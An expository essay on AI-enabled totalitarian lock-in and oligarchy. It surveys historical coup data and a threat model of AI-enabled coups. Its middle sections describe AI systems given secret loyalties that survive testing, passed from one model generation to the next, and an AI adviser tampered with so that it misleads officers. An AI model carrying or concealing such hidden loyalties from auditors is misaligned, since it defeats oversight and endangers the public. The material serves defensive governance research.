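# Totalitarian lock-in and AI-enabled oligarchy: the case for governance research to prevent them

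## What lock-in and AI-enabled oligarchy mean, and the argument in outline

Totalitarian lock-in is a possible future in which a dictatorship uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to control nearly all of public and private life, and keeps that control for a very long time. AI-enabled oligarchy is a related possibility in which a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can stop it, because AI systems do work that rulers have always needed many people's cooperation to do. Both could happen even if AI systems do exactly what the people in charge tell them to do.

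Some researchers and funders hold that preventing totalitarian lock-in and AI-enabled oligarchy deserves high priority, and that much of the work lies in laws, institutions and oversight. The field is young. In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, Longview Philanthropy invited work on subjects as varied as autonomous weapons, taxation and the detection of hidden goals in AI models. It warned applicants that current understanding "will likely prove incomplete and partly wrong".

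### Four terms that come apart

A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control nearly all of public and private life, not only the government. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia in this way from 1975 to 1979. They emptied the cities, abolished money and murdered about a quarter of the population, a case that 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* uses to show what a few people with unchecked power can do. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit organisation that advises people on careers, and it publishes profiles of the problems it considers most pressing.)

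An oligarchy is rule by a small group, whether its power comes from office, wealth or control of technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who wrote that profile and works at the research organisation Forethought, imagines an oligarchic United States that still holds elections. The candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and where investment goes, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

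Extreme power concentration means that very few people make the important decisions and the rest cannot check or remove them. In an invented story in the 80,000 Hours profile, a government council directs all American AI development, and the executives of two companies supply the systems that draft the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information its members see. When the president wants to block a merger between the two companies, economic models that the council generated predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Every office of state still exists in this story. The story is far from the present, when no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

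Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as who rules, will very probably persist for a very long time. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways*, whose author started the lock-in research group Formation Research, puts the span at centuries, millennia or longer. A mild example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlived the reasons for its layout. In the political case that worries researchers, a government of AI systems keeps enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler dies.

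The four conditions often occur separately. The Khmer Rouge were as totalitarian as any regime on record, but the Vietnamese army drove them from power in under four years. The America Hadshar describes is prosperous and still votes, so it is an oligarchy without being totalitarian. Its oligarchs might also quarrel among themselves or lose to a rival country, so it may not last. Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. *Here Are The Pathways* has a separate category for lasting concentration of power that grows out of economic or political imbalances, without an overthrow. A safeguard against military coups would therefore do little about an oligarchy that forms through the market, and how past dictatorships fell may be a poor guide to how a system that never abolished elections could end.

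For years, writing on AI lock-in usually focused on the most extreme case, a world dictatorship that nobody could dislodge. *Here Are The Pathways* traces the idea of AI lock-in to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that every past totalitarian regime eventually gave way to outside force, internal resistance or a drift in values, and asks whether new technology could remove those limits. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judged such an outcome not particularly likely, but too serious to dismiss. In 2025 attention shifted to a nearer and smaller risk, the seizure of a single state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published a study of AI-enabled coups, meaning illegitimate seizures of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power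 grabs* introduced the idea to a wider audience. Economists came to the subject through different concerns. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warned of an "AI oligarchy" produced by market concentration and by elites who no longer need anyone's labour. The newer 80,000 Hours profile covers coups, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand events, and it recommends "power concentration" as a less adversarial phrase than "power grabs".

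### Acquisition, disempowerment, entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs give the most careful definition so far in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). Adapting the sociologist Max Weber's account, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A scenario counts as extreme AI-driven power concentration only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

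Their account of acquisition uses some terms from the AI industry. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

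One actor might gain much better AI than everyone else slowly, as a small lead compounds, or quickly, through an intelligence explosion in one laboratory. An actor could also gain it suddenly, by hacking AI systems or taking control of them by force or decree. Hardware is a second source of advantage, and it is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A determined actor would therefore have few suppliers to capture or coerce, although the market power these companies hold falls short of the power to govern.

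Stead and Hobbs add that a developer might sell its systems to everybody and still keep almost all of the economic gain, so wide access to AI does not by itself keep power spread out.

Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Stead and Hobbs say the harm begins when someone exercises power against others. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that, at least on some philosophical views, losing any say over the future is a harm even under a benevolent ruler. Stead and Hobbs list several mechanisms of entrenchment, including AI systems replacing a ruler's human allies and societies becoming unable to function without AI.

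Because entrenchment is part of the definition, a junta that used AI to seize a country and fell three years later would not qualify. Nor would a permanent seizure of one small state, since Stead and Hobbs's definition concerns a majority of people worldwide. Longview Philanthropy also includes "durable control" in its description of the problem. Under the looser usage given earlier, the junta could count as extreme power concentration within its own country, whether or not its rule lasted. The looser usage lets someone who doubts that any regime can last for centuries still ask how likely a seizure is. But an author's probability for this broader event is weak evidence about the probability of the narrower one, which requires entrenchment.

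### The argument for priority

Longview Philanthropy compresses its reasoning into three claims. AI could enable a small group to gain extreme control over everyone else's lives, key steps towards this could occur within five years, and escape might be extremely difficult. An argument that governance research in particular deserves high priority needs more than that. It has six premises:

1. Advanced AI could let a few people gain control over everyone else.
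2. That control could last for a very long time.
3. The result would be very bad.
4. Solving the alignment problem, that is, making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend, would not prevent it.
5. Societies can impose governance controls where they cannot impose technical ones.
6. Few people work on the problem.

A technical control is a safeguard built into a model or its infrastructure, such as training the model to refuse certain orders or restricting access to its weights. A governance control, such as a duty to disclose information or an independent auditor, rests on law, contract, institutions or oversight.

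The evidence for these premises is very uneven. There is a long historical record of how small groups gained control through coups and the decay of democracies, but none of it involves advanced AI. The evidence on AI's role has to come from threat models, economic theory, studies of how governments already use AI, and experiments on persuasion and hidden loyalties. The claim that control could last is even harder to test, because nobody can observe a thousand-year regime. It has to be assessed using the record of what ended earlier dictatorships and theoretical work on whether AI could remove those causes.

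How bad the result would be is partly a historical question about unchecked rulers and partly an ethical one. 80,000 Hours lists reasons it might not be so bad, though it does not find them compelling: AI might make even powerless people very rich, and a ruler who feels perfectly secure has less reason to torture dissidents. Replying to a reader of *Here Are The Pathways*, its author agreed that concentrated power is not inherently bad and said the aim is to prevent the worst cases.

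The alignment premise rests mostly on conceptual argument. Statutes, contracts and the conduct of companies and governments in 2026 matter most to the comparison of controls. Headcounts and grant totals bear on the last premise, and surveys and expert judgement bear on the argument as a whole.

The consequences for the argument depend on which premise is false. If AI could not give a few people control, or if the result would be tolerable, most of the case would fail. If they could win control but not keep it, the political danger would still be serious, but more ordinary in scale. If technical controls were as easy to impose as governance controls, the problem would be just as grave, but more of the money should go to engineers.

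### Why alignment does not settle the matter

Most research on catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* (by a EuroSafeAI researcher, and distinct from the profile of the same name) reproduces two three-step outlines in which Davidson compares this danger with that of people using AI to seize power. Both begin with humanity developing superhuman AI. In the first, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, then seizes it for itself. In the second, a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group.

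The two outlines differ at the second step, which determines who holds power in the third. In the first outline, the AI pursues its own goals at this step, which successful alignment research would prevent. In the second, the AI already does what its controllers want, so alignment research would not prevent it. Solving alignment might even make the second outline more likely. 80,000 Hours observes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI they suspect is misaligned, since it could turn against them, and solving alignment would remove that worry.

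Carvalho makes the same point with an animated film in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. He interprets the yogurt as the economic and political elite that AI will create, though most viewers would take it for AI itself. He says it also matters "who controls those who control the AI".

How far the parallel holds depends on what "alignment" means. The LessWrong post assumes that AI "reliably does what its operators want", and on that meaning the argument is sound. A developer could instead build law-following AI, which refuses illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. Such a system might well block a coup, but the person who decides whether to build it that way may be the person it is meant to restrain. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that people in authority might remove safeguards once these become inconvenient. Alignment techniques could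 therefore be part of the answer, but the premise still holds to the extent that someone other than the operator must have a say in how they are used.

The parallel fits the economic route to oligarchy less well, because that route doesn't require anyone to seize anything. Encouragingly, the parallel does imply that some defences serve both purposes. An alignment audit, in which investigators examine a model for hidden goals, could expose a goal that arose by accident in training as well as one that an insider planted.

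### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare global problems usually ask how much is at stake (scale), how little effort already goes into each problem (neglectedness), and how much more effort would achieve (tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability). Neglectedness matters because the first researchers in a field can usually take its best opportunities, which are gone by the time the thousandth arrives. In the argument above, the claims about control, its duration and its harm establish the scale. The claim about alignment prevents double counting, because if alignment work would also solve this problem, there would be no separate case for funding work on it.

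The available figures on neglectedness are rough. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations, not all of them full-time, and as of September 2025 it knew of only one public grant round, worth $4 million. The LessWrong post puts the full-time number at "perhaps a dozen". Longview Philanthropy's 2026 round, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, suggests that the field is growing, so these counts may already be low. They come from people in the field who would like it to be larger, and they depend on which work is included. They leave out constitutional lawyers who litigate over emergency powers and officials who enforce competition law, though both do relevant work.

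Tractability is the least settled of the three. 80,000 Hours says that so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows what works. It also says that alignment audits and internal security at AI companies, both technical measures, seem "quite tractable", which is in tension with the premise that governance controls can work where technical ones cannot. The LessWrong post, written by someone with a technical background, nonetheless says that policy will probably have the largest effect. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says that public-sector AI systems almost never ship with safeguards switched on by default. If so, these views may be compatible, because part of the difficulty with technical controls is that nobody with authority requires them. Governance also has risks. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight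 of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

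## Historical evidence: what has limited and ended dictatorships

Political scientists have catalogued most of the dictatorships since the Second World War. Their counts are the best available evidence for testing whether a few people could take control and whether they could keep it. Dictators in this period had more to fear from their own colleagues than from the public, and very few of their regimes lasted close to a century.

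### How dictators fall and how long regimes last

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) lists 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. The list leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules. Svolik could establish what happened in 303 of the 316 cases.

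| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

"Coup" here includes both Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964, when party colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev, and the overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah by officers in 1966. Coups remain the most common way dictators left power even when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

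Svolik's explanation is that almost no dictator controls enough resources to rule alone. He needs allies, and no court can enforce a bargain between him and them. If he takes more than his agreed share of power, their only real deterrent is the threat to replace him. That threat is unreliable, because allies who misjudge their chances of removing him may be killed. A ruler who gets away with several small seizures of power can therefore become too strong for his inner circle to challenge. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all became that strong. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army removed Saddam and an uprising ended Qaddafi's rule.

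The categories in the table overlap. Nicolae Ceaușescu's fall in Romania counts as an uprising because a crowd of roughly 100,000 turned against him in Bucharest in 1989. But he had ordered his security forces to disperse the protesters, and he fell when the army refused to keep using force.

Dictatorships often survive the fall of a dictator. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and little else changed. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore dated regimes separately from leaders. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine whose interests the leadership represents and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people.

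The median regime lasted 14 years, while leaders lost power after about seven years on average. Among military regimes and personalist ones (where one man controls policy and appointments), the median was eight years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of collapse in any given year, compared with about 13% for military regimes.

Even the monarchies' failure rate is far too high for lock-in. If it stayed constant, half of all monarchies would fall within 34 years, about 13% would last a century, and fewer than two in a billion would last a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need an annual failure rate of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. This is only a rough guide, because the rate may well fall as a regime ages, but it suggests that AI would have to remove nearly all the usual causes of collapse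 for lock-in to occur.

Countries often remain dictatorships after a particular regime falls. More than half of the collapses that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. By one widely used measure, the median unbroken spell of autocracy was 28 years. Fewer than one in five regimes removed by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes. Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between these countries, but if the pattern is causal, it favours preventing a seizure of power over planning to reverse one.

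### Why some coups succeed

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They merged 14 earlier datasets and checked the events against news reports and other sources. They counted an attempt only if soldiers or other members of the state apparatus illegally and openly tried to unseat the chief executive, and a success only if the perpetrators held power for at least seven days.

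Coup attempts have had about an even chance of success, but that figure covers only plots that reached open action. Powell and Thyne left out rumours and foiled conspiracies, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. Attempts became rarer after a peak in the mid-1960s, but they have not stopped. On his website for the data, Powell tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and he warns that substantial revisions are coming.

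Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) tries to explain why some coups succeed with a handful of soldiers while others fail with the whole high command behind them. It draws on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and some 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the common views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

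Suppose, in a simplified model, that an officer believes a coup will succeed with probability *p*. He would lose *L* by joining a coup that fails and *K* by resisting one that succeeds. He does better to join if *p* × *K* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or when *p* exceeds *L*/(*K* + *L*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If failed plotters face a firing squad while defeated loyalists only lose their jobs, *L* might be nine times *K*, and the threshold rises to nine in ten.

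The officer's estimate of *p* depends on what he thinks other officers will do, and they are making the same calculation about him. A national broadcast can change the outcome because every officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. The officer's opinion of the plotters is not part of the calculation, and most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana did say that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

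### Moscow, August 1991

The failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev is a hard test for the view that coups are battles. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* recounts that eight senior Soviet officials declared themselves a State Committee for the State of Emergency. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the high-level officers supported them. Their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, was in the parliament building with far fewer troops and a crowd outside.

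The committee had soldiers in the television studios, but the state news programme *Vremya* still broadcast a report on the resistance. Columbia Journalism Review describes its footage of Yeltsin on a tank and of barricades in the streets. On 20 August the programme also interviewed soldiers and officers whom the committee had sent into Moscow. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup Video* notes that by answering their questions, the officers broke an even stronger taboo than the journalists did.

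Yeltsin's side also spread the story, much of it untrue, that troops were abandoning the committee in large numbers. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, the decisive moment came when the plotters, almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off the attack on parliament. In a memoir in The Moscow Times (2018), a news anchor says that the military and political elite shifted their loyalty to Yeltsin once they saw on official television that the coup was failing. Gorbachev was out of power for three days.

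The committee had much the same weapons at the end as at the beginning, so the change in expectations explains the outcome better than the balance of force does. It is harder to show that only expectations mattered. Some officers may have hesitated because they thought the order to attack was wrong, and readers of a memoir written years later cannot tell that motive from a wish to join the winners.

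Orbach accepts Singh's coordination theory but disputes his claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter. During the attempted coup against Hitler in July 1944, conspirators assured other officers that the whole army was with them, but they lost support once the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Turkish rebels seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. In each case, people's views about who had the right to rule shaped their guesses about what others would do. These examples are consistent with Singh's theory, but legitimacy matters more to coordination than he allows.

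### Coup-proofing and what democracies do instead

Rulers who fear coups try to make it hard for conspirators to gather enough support. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, described the usual methods. The ruler puts relatives and members of his own sect or tribe in command of sensitive units. He builds a second armed force alongside the regular army and sets up several security agencies that watch one another as well as the public. An officer planning a coup must then guess what the parallel force will do, because asking is dangerous.

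These measures have drawbacks. Armed forces that distrust each other cooperate badly in war. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that rival forces make a coup more likely to fail, but that creating a new force can provoke worried officers into attempting one. Fighting between the forces can also grow into a civil war.

A dictator's guards may rebel, as Cameroon's Republican Guard did in 1984. Talking Drums' *Why did the coup in Cameroon fail?* (1984) reports that the guard took the radio station, the presidential palace and the airport but still lost, although much smaller and worse-equipped groups had succeeded elsewhere in West Africa. Even a loyal guard may not be enough to stop a coup. Nkrumah's account of the 1966 coup, published by Modern Ghana, says that his guards let through only eight of the 124 soldiers whom the rebels had assigned to the radio station.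 Nkrumah was not a neutral witness, but eight soldiers were apparently enough. In the dawn broadcast that Dowse reproduces, Colonel Kotoka announced that the army and police had taken over the government and dismissed Nkrumah.

Established democracies depend less on setting armed men against each other. Most citizens and officials accept that the winner of an election is entitled to govern, so a usurper lacks legitimacy. Officers learn that obeying lawful civilian authority is part of their profession. A usurper must also overcome several veto points, such as courts, legislatures and regional governments, each of which can refuse to cooperate. In terms of Singh's theory, these conditions lower every officer's estimate of *p* before a coup begins, because each expects the others to refuse.

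Europe had only 12 of the 457 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data, and four succeeded. This fits the argument but does not prove it, because Europe was also richer than most regions and had dictatorships for much of the period.

Democratic protections are weaker when the person seizing power already holds office, because an elected leader starts out with legitimacy, the chain of command and often a legal argument. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 events in which the chief executive took extra powers, so their totals understate this danger. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which covers such self-coups from 1945 to 2024, concludes that leaders who extend their own rule tend to stay in power longer than leaders who arrive by coup. Part of the difference may be selection, because a president strong enough to rewrite the rules was probably already secure. Even so, safeguards should be designed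 against elected leaders as well as rebellious generals.

### Whose cooperation rulers have needed

Ceaușescu's soldiers would not keep shooting, and the Soviet coup plotters did not trust theirs to attack. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, so researchers worry that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. This raises the question of how many people a ruler needs, and which ones.

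A government with oil revenue can pay its forces without taxing its citizens much, and several oil states have lasted a long time with narrow support. Geddes and colleagues judged most of the ruling monarchs of the Middle East and North Africa, many of whom have oil, unlikely to fall. But the Shah, who settled policy with a small group of advisers he had chosen himself, lost power after mass protests despite Iran's oil. Qaddafi and Saddam also had oil and lost power. Even the durable monarchies depend on ruling families, paid armies and civil servants, and oil money helps largely because it buys their cooperation.

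South Africa before 1994 held competitive elections, but most of the population could not vote, and Geddes and colleagues classify it as an oligarchy. The minority who could vote still numbered in the millions.

Rulers have often held power without the consent of the public, but the evidence suggests that none has held it without a large number of people to fight, police and administer for him, and AI might take over those jobs.

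A dictator's dependence on many people also protects nobody if they cannot act together. Stalin relied on millions of soldiers and officials, but after the purges none of them could safely be the first to oppose him. A future ruler might gain as much from technology that stops subordinates from conferring as from technology that replaces them.

### Limits of the record

The figures reflect a particular period, since most of the coups took place during decolonisation and the Cold War, when the superpowers propped up some dictatorships and undermined others. The monarchies in the sample are partly survivors, since weaker monarchies had already fallen. Geddes and colleagues warn that their descriptive data cannot explain why some kinds of regime are more likely than others to give way to democracy. The same caution applies to how long regimes last, because poverty, ethnic conflict and weak institutions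 may produce both a personalist dictator and his violent end. The economist Bryan Caplan has examined whether totalitarian rule could last, but there have been too few totalitarian regimes for reliable statistics.

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's data, but that count is weak evidence of how much rulers feared it, and none of them ruled without foreign rivals. The datasets also have no good category for an oligarchy that forms through the market while elections continue.

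The most serious gap is that all 280 regimes relied on human soldiers and officials. Automated forces that never hesitated or changed sides could reduce the failure rate below any in the data. They could also raise it if a rival needed to win over only the few people who controlled them.

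## Threat models: how AI could let a small group seize power

A threat model describes how someone could reach a harmful goal and which defences would have to fail. The most complete one for an AI-enabled coup is in *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who ask what would happen if AI systems could do the work of a ruler's soldiers and officials. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are best placed to stage such a coup. They make no claim about how many of these people would want to, but they think the most likely plotter is someone who at first wants only a little more power.

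Davidson and colleagues assume AI far beyond anything that existed when they wrote: systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, administering a state, persuading people and breaking into computers, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Such systems would also be numerous. They expect the largest AI company to command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030, and published estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, that company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even a million expert workers would be far more help than any conspiracy has ever had.

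Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

### Singular loyalty

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it puts one person or a small group ahead of the law and everyone else. Such loyalty makes a coup possible only if a powerful institution, such as an army or a ministry, has replaced many of its staff with AI systems that obey its leader even when the orders are illegal.

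Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, because courts, legislators and journalists would watch military and government systems closely. They worry that an army could acquire the flaw without anyone arguing for it. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should prevail when the two conflict. The robots behave well until the head of state gives an illegal order, and then some carry it out.

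Heads of state could exploit singular loyalty most easily, because they can ask for it openly. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that no military has ever required its drones to check whether an order is lawful. A president could therefore present obedient robots as a continuation of normal practice. Davidson believes the United States Constitution is clearly intended to limit a president's control of the armed forces, but he is not confident that its wording, which predates robot armies by two centuries, would rule out an obedient robot army. Company executives could do something similar on a smaller scale. If a developer replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, the system will do some things that a conscientious engineer would refuse.

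The obvious defence is a rule, adopted before deployment, that military AI must obey the law over its commander's orders and that no single person may direct enough of it to stage a coup. Such a rule would be hard to write. AI systems often know less about their situation than a human officer would, and a commander can lie to them about recent events. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law requires. If AI systems were trained to defer completely to a supreme court, the judges could stage the coup themselves. Davidson suggests that the AI could instead predict how the judges would rule if they were acting reasonably and in good faith, a standard that is vaguer but harder to abuse.

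Filan also pointed out that people sometimes have good reason to break the law. The United States began with an illegal secession. Davidson agreed and said that a country that automates its army will have decided in advance, perhaps without noticing, which side the army takes in a future crisis.

### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a singular loyalty hidden from the people who deploy, use or inspect the AI system. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests in any situation, as a human spy does, whereas an ordinary backdoor makes a model misbehave only on a few unusual inputs.

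Somebody would have to build the loyalty into the system unnoticed, and it would have to survive testing. An important institution would then have to adopt that system or one that it helped build. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult with a prominent model, because the known ways of training a model to deceive were crude and needed a lot of technical work by people who might reveal the plan. They expect automated AI research to remove this obstacle. If AI systems do the research, an executive can order the work without telling another person, and each generation of compromised systems can pass the loyalty on to the next. The loyalty may therefore have been introduced years before an army tests the system it is buying.

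Senior figures at a frontier developer are the main concern, although a government official, an employee or a foreign intelligence service might also try to seize power. A head of state has less need for secrecy.

Auditors could block this route if they had access to a model's internal workings and training records, and if their own AI tools were about as good as the developer's. When one developer is far ahead of everyone else, nobody outside it may be able to check its work. The plotter also risks being discovered later. As Davidson told Filan, someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Developers can make detection more likely by preventing the staff who shape a model's behaviour from seeing the tests that other staff will run on it. Experiments are needed to find out how well current audits detect planted loyalties.

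### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. If those systems are much better than everyone else's, exclusive access is dangerous even when no army or ministry has automated anything.

Access can narrow if fewer projects reach the frontier. According to Davidson and colleagues, the cost of developing a frontier model was rising 2.5-fold each year, so fewer and fewer organisations can afford it. A government might also merge the leading projects to protect them from spies. But the same researchers note that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold each year, so less wealthy groups could often match a frontier model one or two years later, and that the number of groups training very expensive models had grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards.

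Access can also narrow inside a project. Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, and some employees work with versions that lack most of the usual safeguards. As the models become more dangerous, developers have good reasons to limit who may use them. But an executive can still ask for an exemption by citing productivity, and a senior official can do so by citing national security. If AI takes over the research, the human researchers no longer need access.

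An executive at a leading developer would have exclusive access without doing anything unusual, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in the company to get it. Davidson doubts that exclusive access is enough by itself to seize power. He thinks its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to place loyal systems in the army, or technical help in hiding a system's loyalty. Exclusive access therefore makes both of the other risk factors worse.

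Davidson and colleagues propose sharing AI capabilities with several independent groups, including legislators from more than one party, auditors and a project's own employees. They would make AI that is good at strategy and persuasion public wherever possible, since they see little catastrophic risk in doing so. Widely releasing capabilities for weapons design or hacking would arm criminals, so they recommend instead that several parties at least see records of how people use these capabilities.

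### The routes to power

Most of the routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe involve automated armed forces. A plotter would need to control only some of them. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) because the rest of the army did not intervene. Davidson argues that the same could happen with machines if a tenth of them were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A safeguard that programmed military AI to stay out of politics could therefore help a plotter, because it would guarantee that most of the army stood aside.

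| Route | What must already exist | Who is best placed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated forces obey one leader | Widely deployed autonomous weapons with a flawed chain of command | Head of state or senior officers | Procurement rules, courts, legislators |
| Automated forces have a secret loyalty | Widely deployed autonomous weapons that compromised AI helped to design | Leaders of a frontier developer | Independent audits, several suppliers |
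| Someone hacks the automated forces | Widely deployed autonomous weapons that share the same flaws | Whoever has much better cyber capabilities than the defenders | Varied software, defenders with equally good AI |
| Someone builds a private force | Automated factories and a very large lead in weapons research | Leaders of a dominant company, or officials who abuse procurement | Early detection, action against monopolies |
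| An elected leader dismantles the checks on his power | Loyal AI systems in government, or much better AI than the opposition has | Head of state | Courts, legislators, elections, officials who refuse |

The table simplifies the military routes, because a general-purpose model from an AI company would not directly control every drone and vehicle. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. A company that wanted secret control of them all would need its AI to build that control into each design, while contractors and military security staff, who already worry about foreign spies, looked for flaws. He says this may be impossible. A head of state would face much less difficulty, because he can order the whole force to obey him and can defend that order in public.

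Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over the country it supplies. He gives two reasons. The manufacturer needs the army's soldiers to operate the weapons, and it is only one of several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a monopoly in frontier AI could leave the country with a single supplier.

A company could also build a military force of its own, without selling weapons to anyone. In the past, anyone raising an army had to recruit and equip thousands of people over a long period, and governments noticed. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its research and then its factories, earns trillions of dollars, and starts making weapons only when the government tries to break it up. Competition lawsuits often take years, so the authorities might act too late. But this is the most speculative route,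 since it depends on robots and a pace of industrial growth that nobody has yet seen. Power stations and factories are also hard to hide, and a government that became alarmed early would still have the only army.

An elected leader could dismantle checks on their power with less new technology than the other routes require. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, and AI played no part in the change. AI systems could replace officials who refuse to carry out a step in a self-coup. They could also let a government use powers it has on paper but lacks the staff to exercise, such as prosecuting every minor offence an opponent commits. If the leader's side alone had the best AI, it would also have better legal and political advice than its opponents throughout the struggle.

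Davidson and colleagues add a variation on the military coup. In their scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters tamper with it so that it tells them all at the same moment that the coup has already succeeded. The adviser would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account of how coups succeed. An army whose officers consulted several independent advisers would be harder to fool.

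### From a path to a probability

A threat model of this kind can show that a path to seizing power exists, or at least that nobody has found a step that makes it impossible. It also identifies steps where defenders could intervene, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely the outcome is.

When Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, he answered 10% and called the figure "very made up". He thought it quite likely that power would concentrate in a few companies and that their leaders would want somewhat more of it. He was much less sure that anyone would take an outrageous step such as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. As an illustration, he gave the attempt and its success a 40% chance each, which multiplies to 16%. With 20% for each, the product would be 4%, and with 60% it would be 36%. No evidence available today could show which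 of these estimates is right. He then said that perhaps he should add the chances for the company route and the head-of-state route, which would raise the total.

Scenarios can also lead people to overestimate a risk. A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. But Davidson and colleagues say their list of routes is incomplete, and the routes they left out add to the total risk.

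### How large AI leads are in late 2026

Several of the routes depend on one group having far better AI than everyone else. Whether a small lead would widen depends on the kind of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, an early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path.

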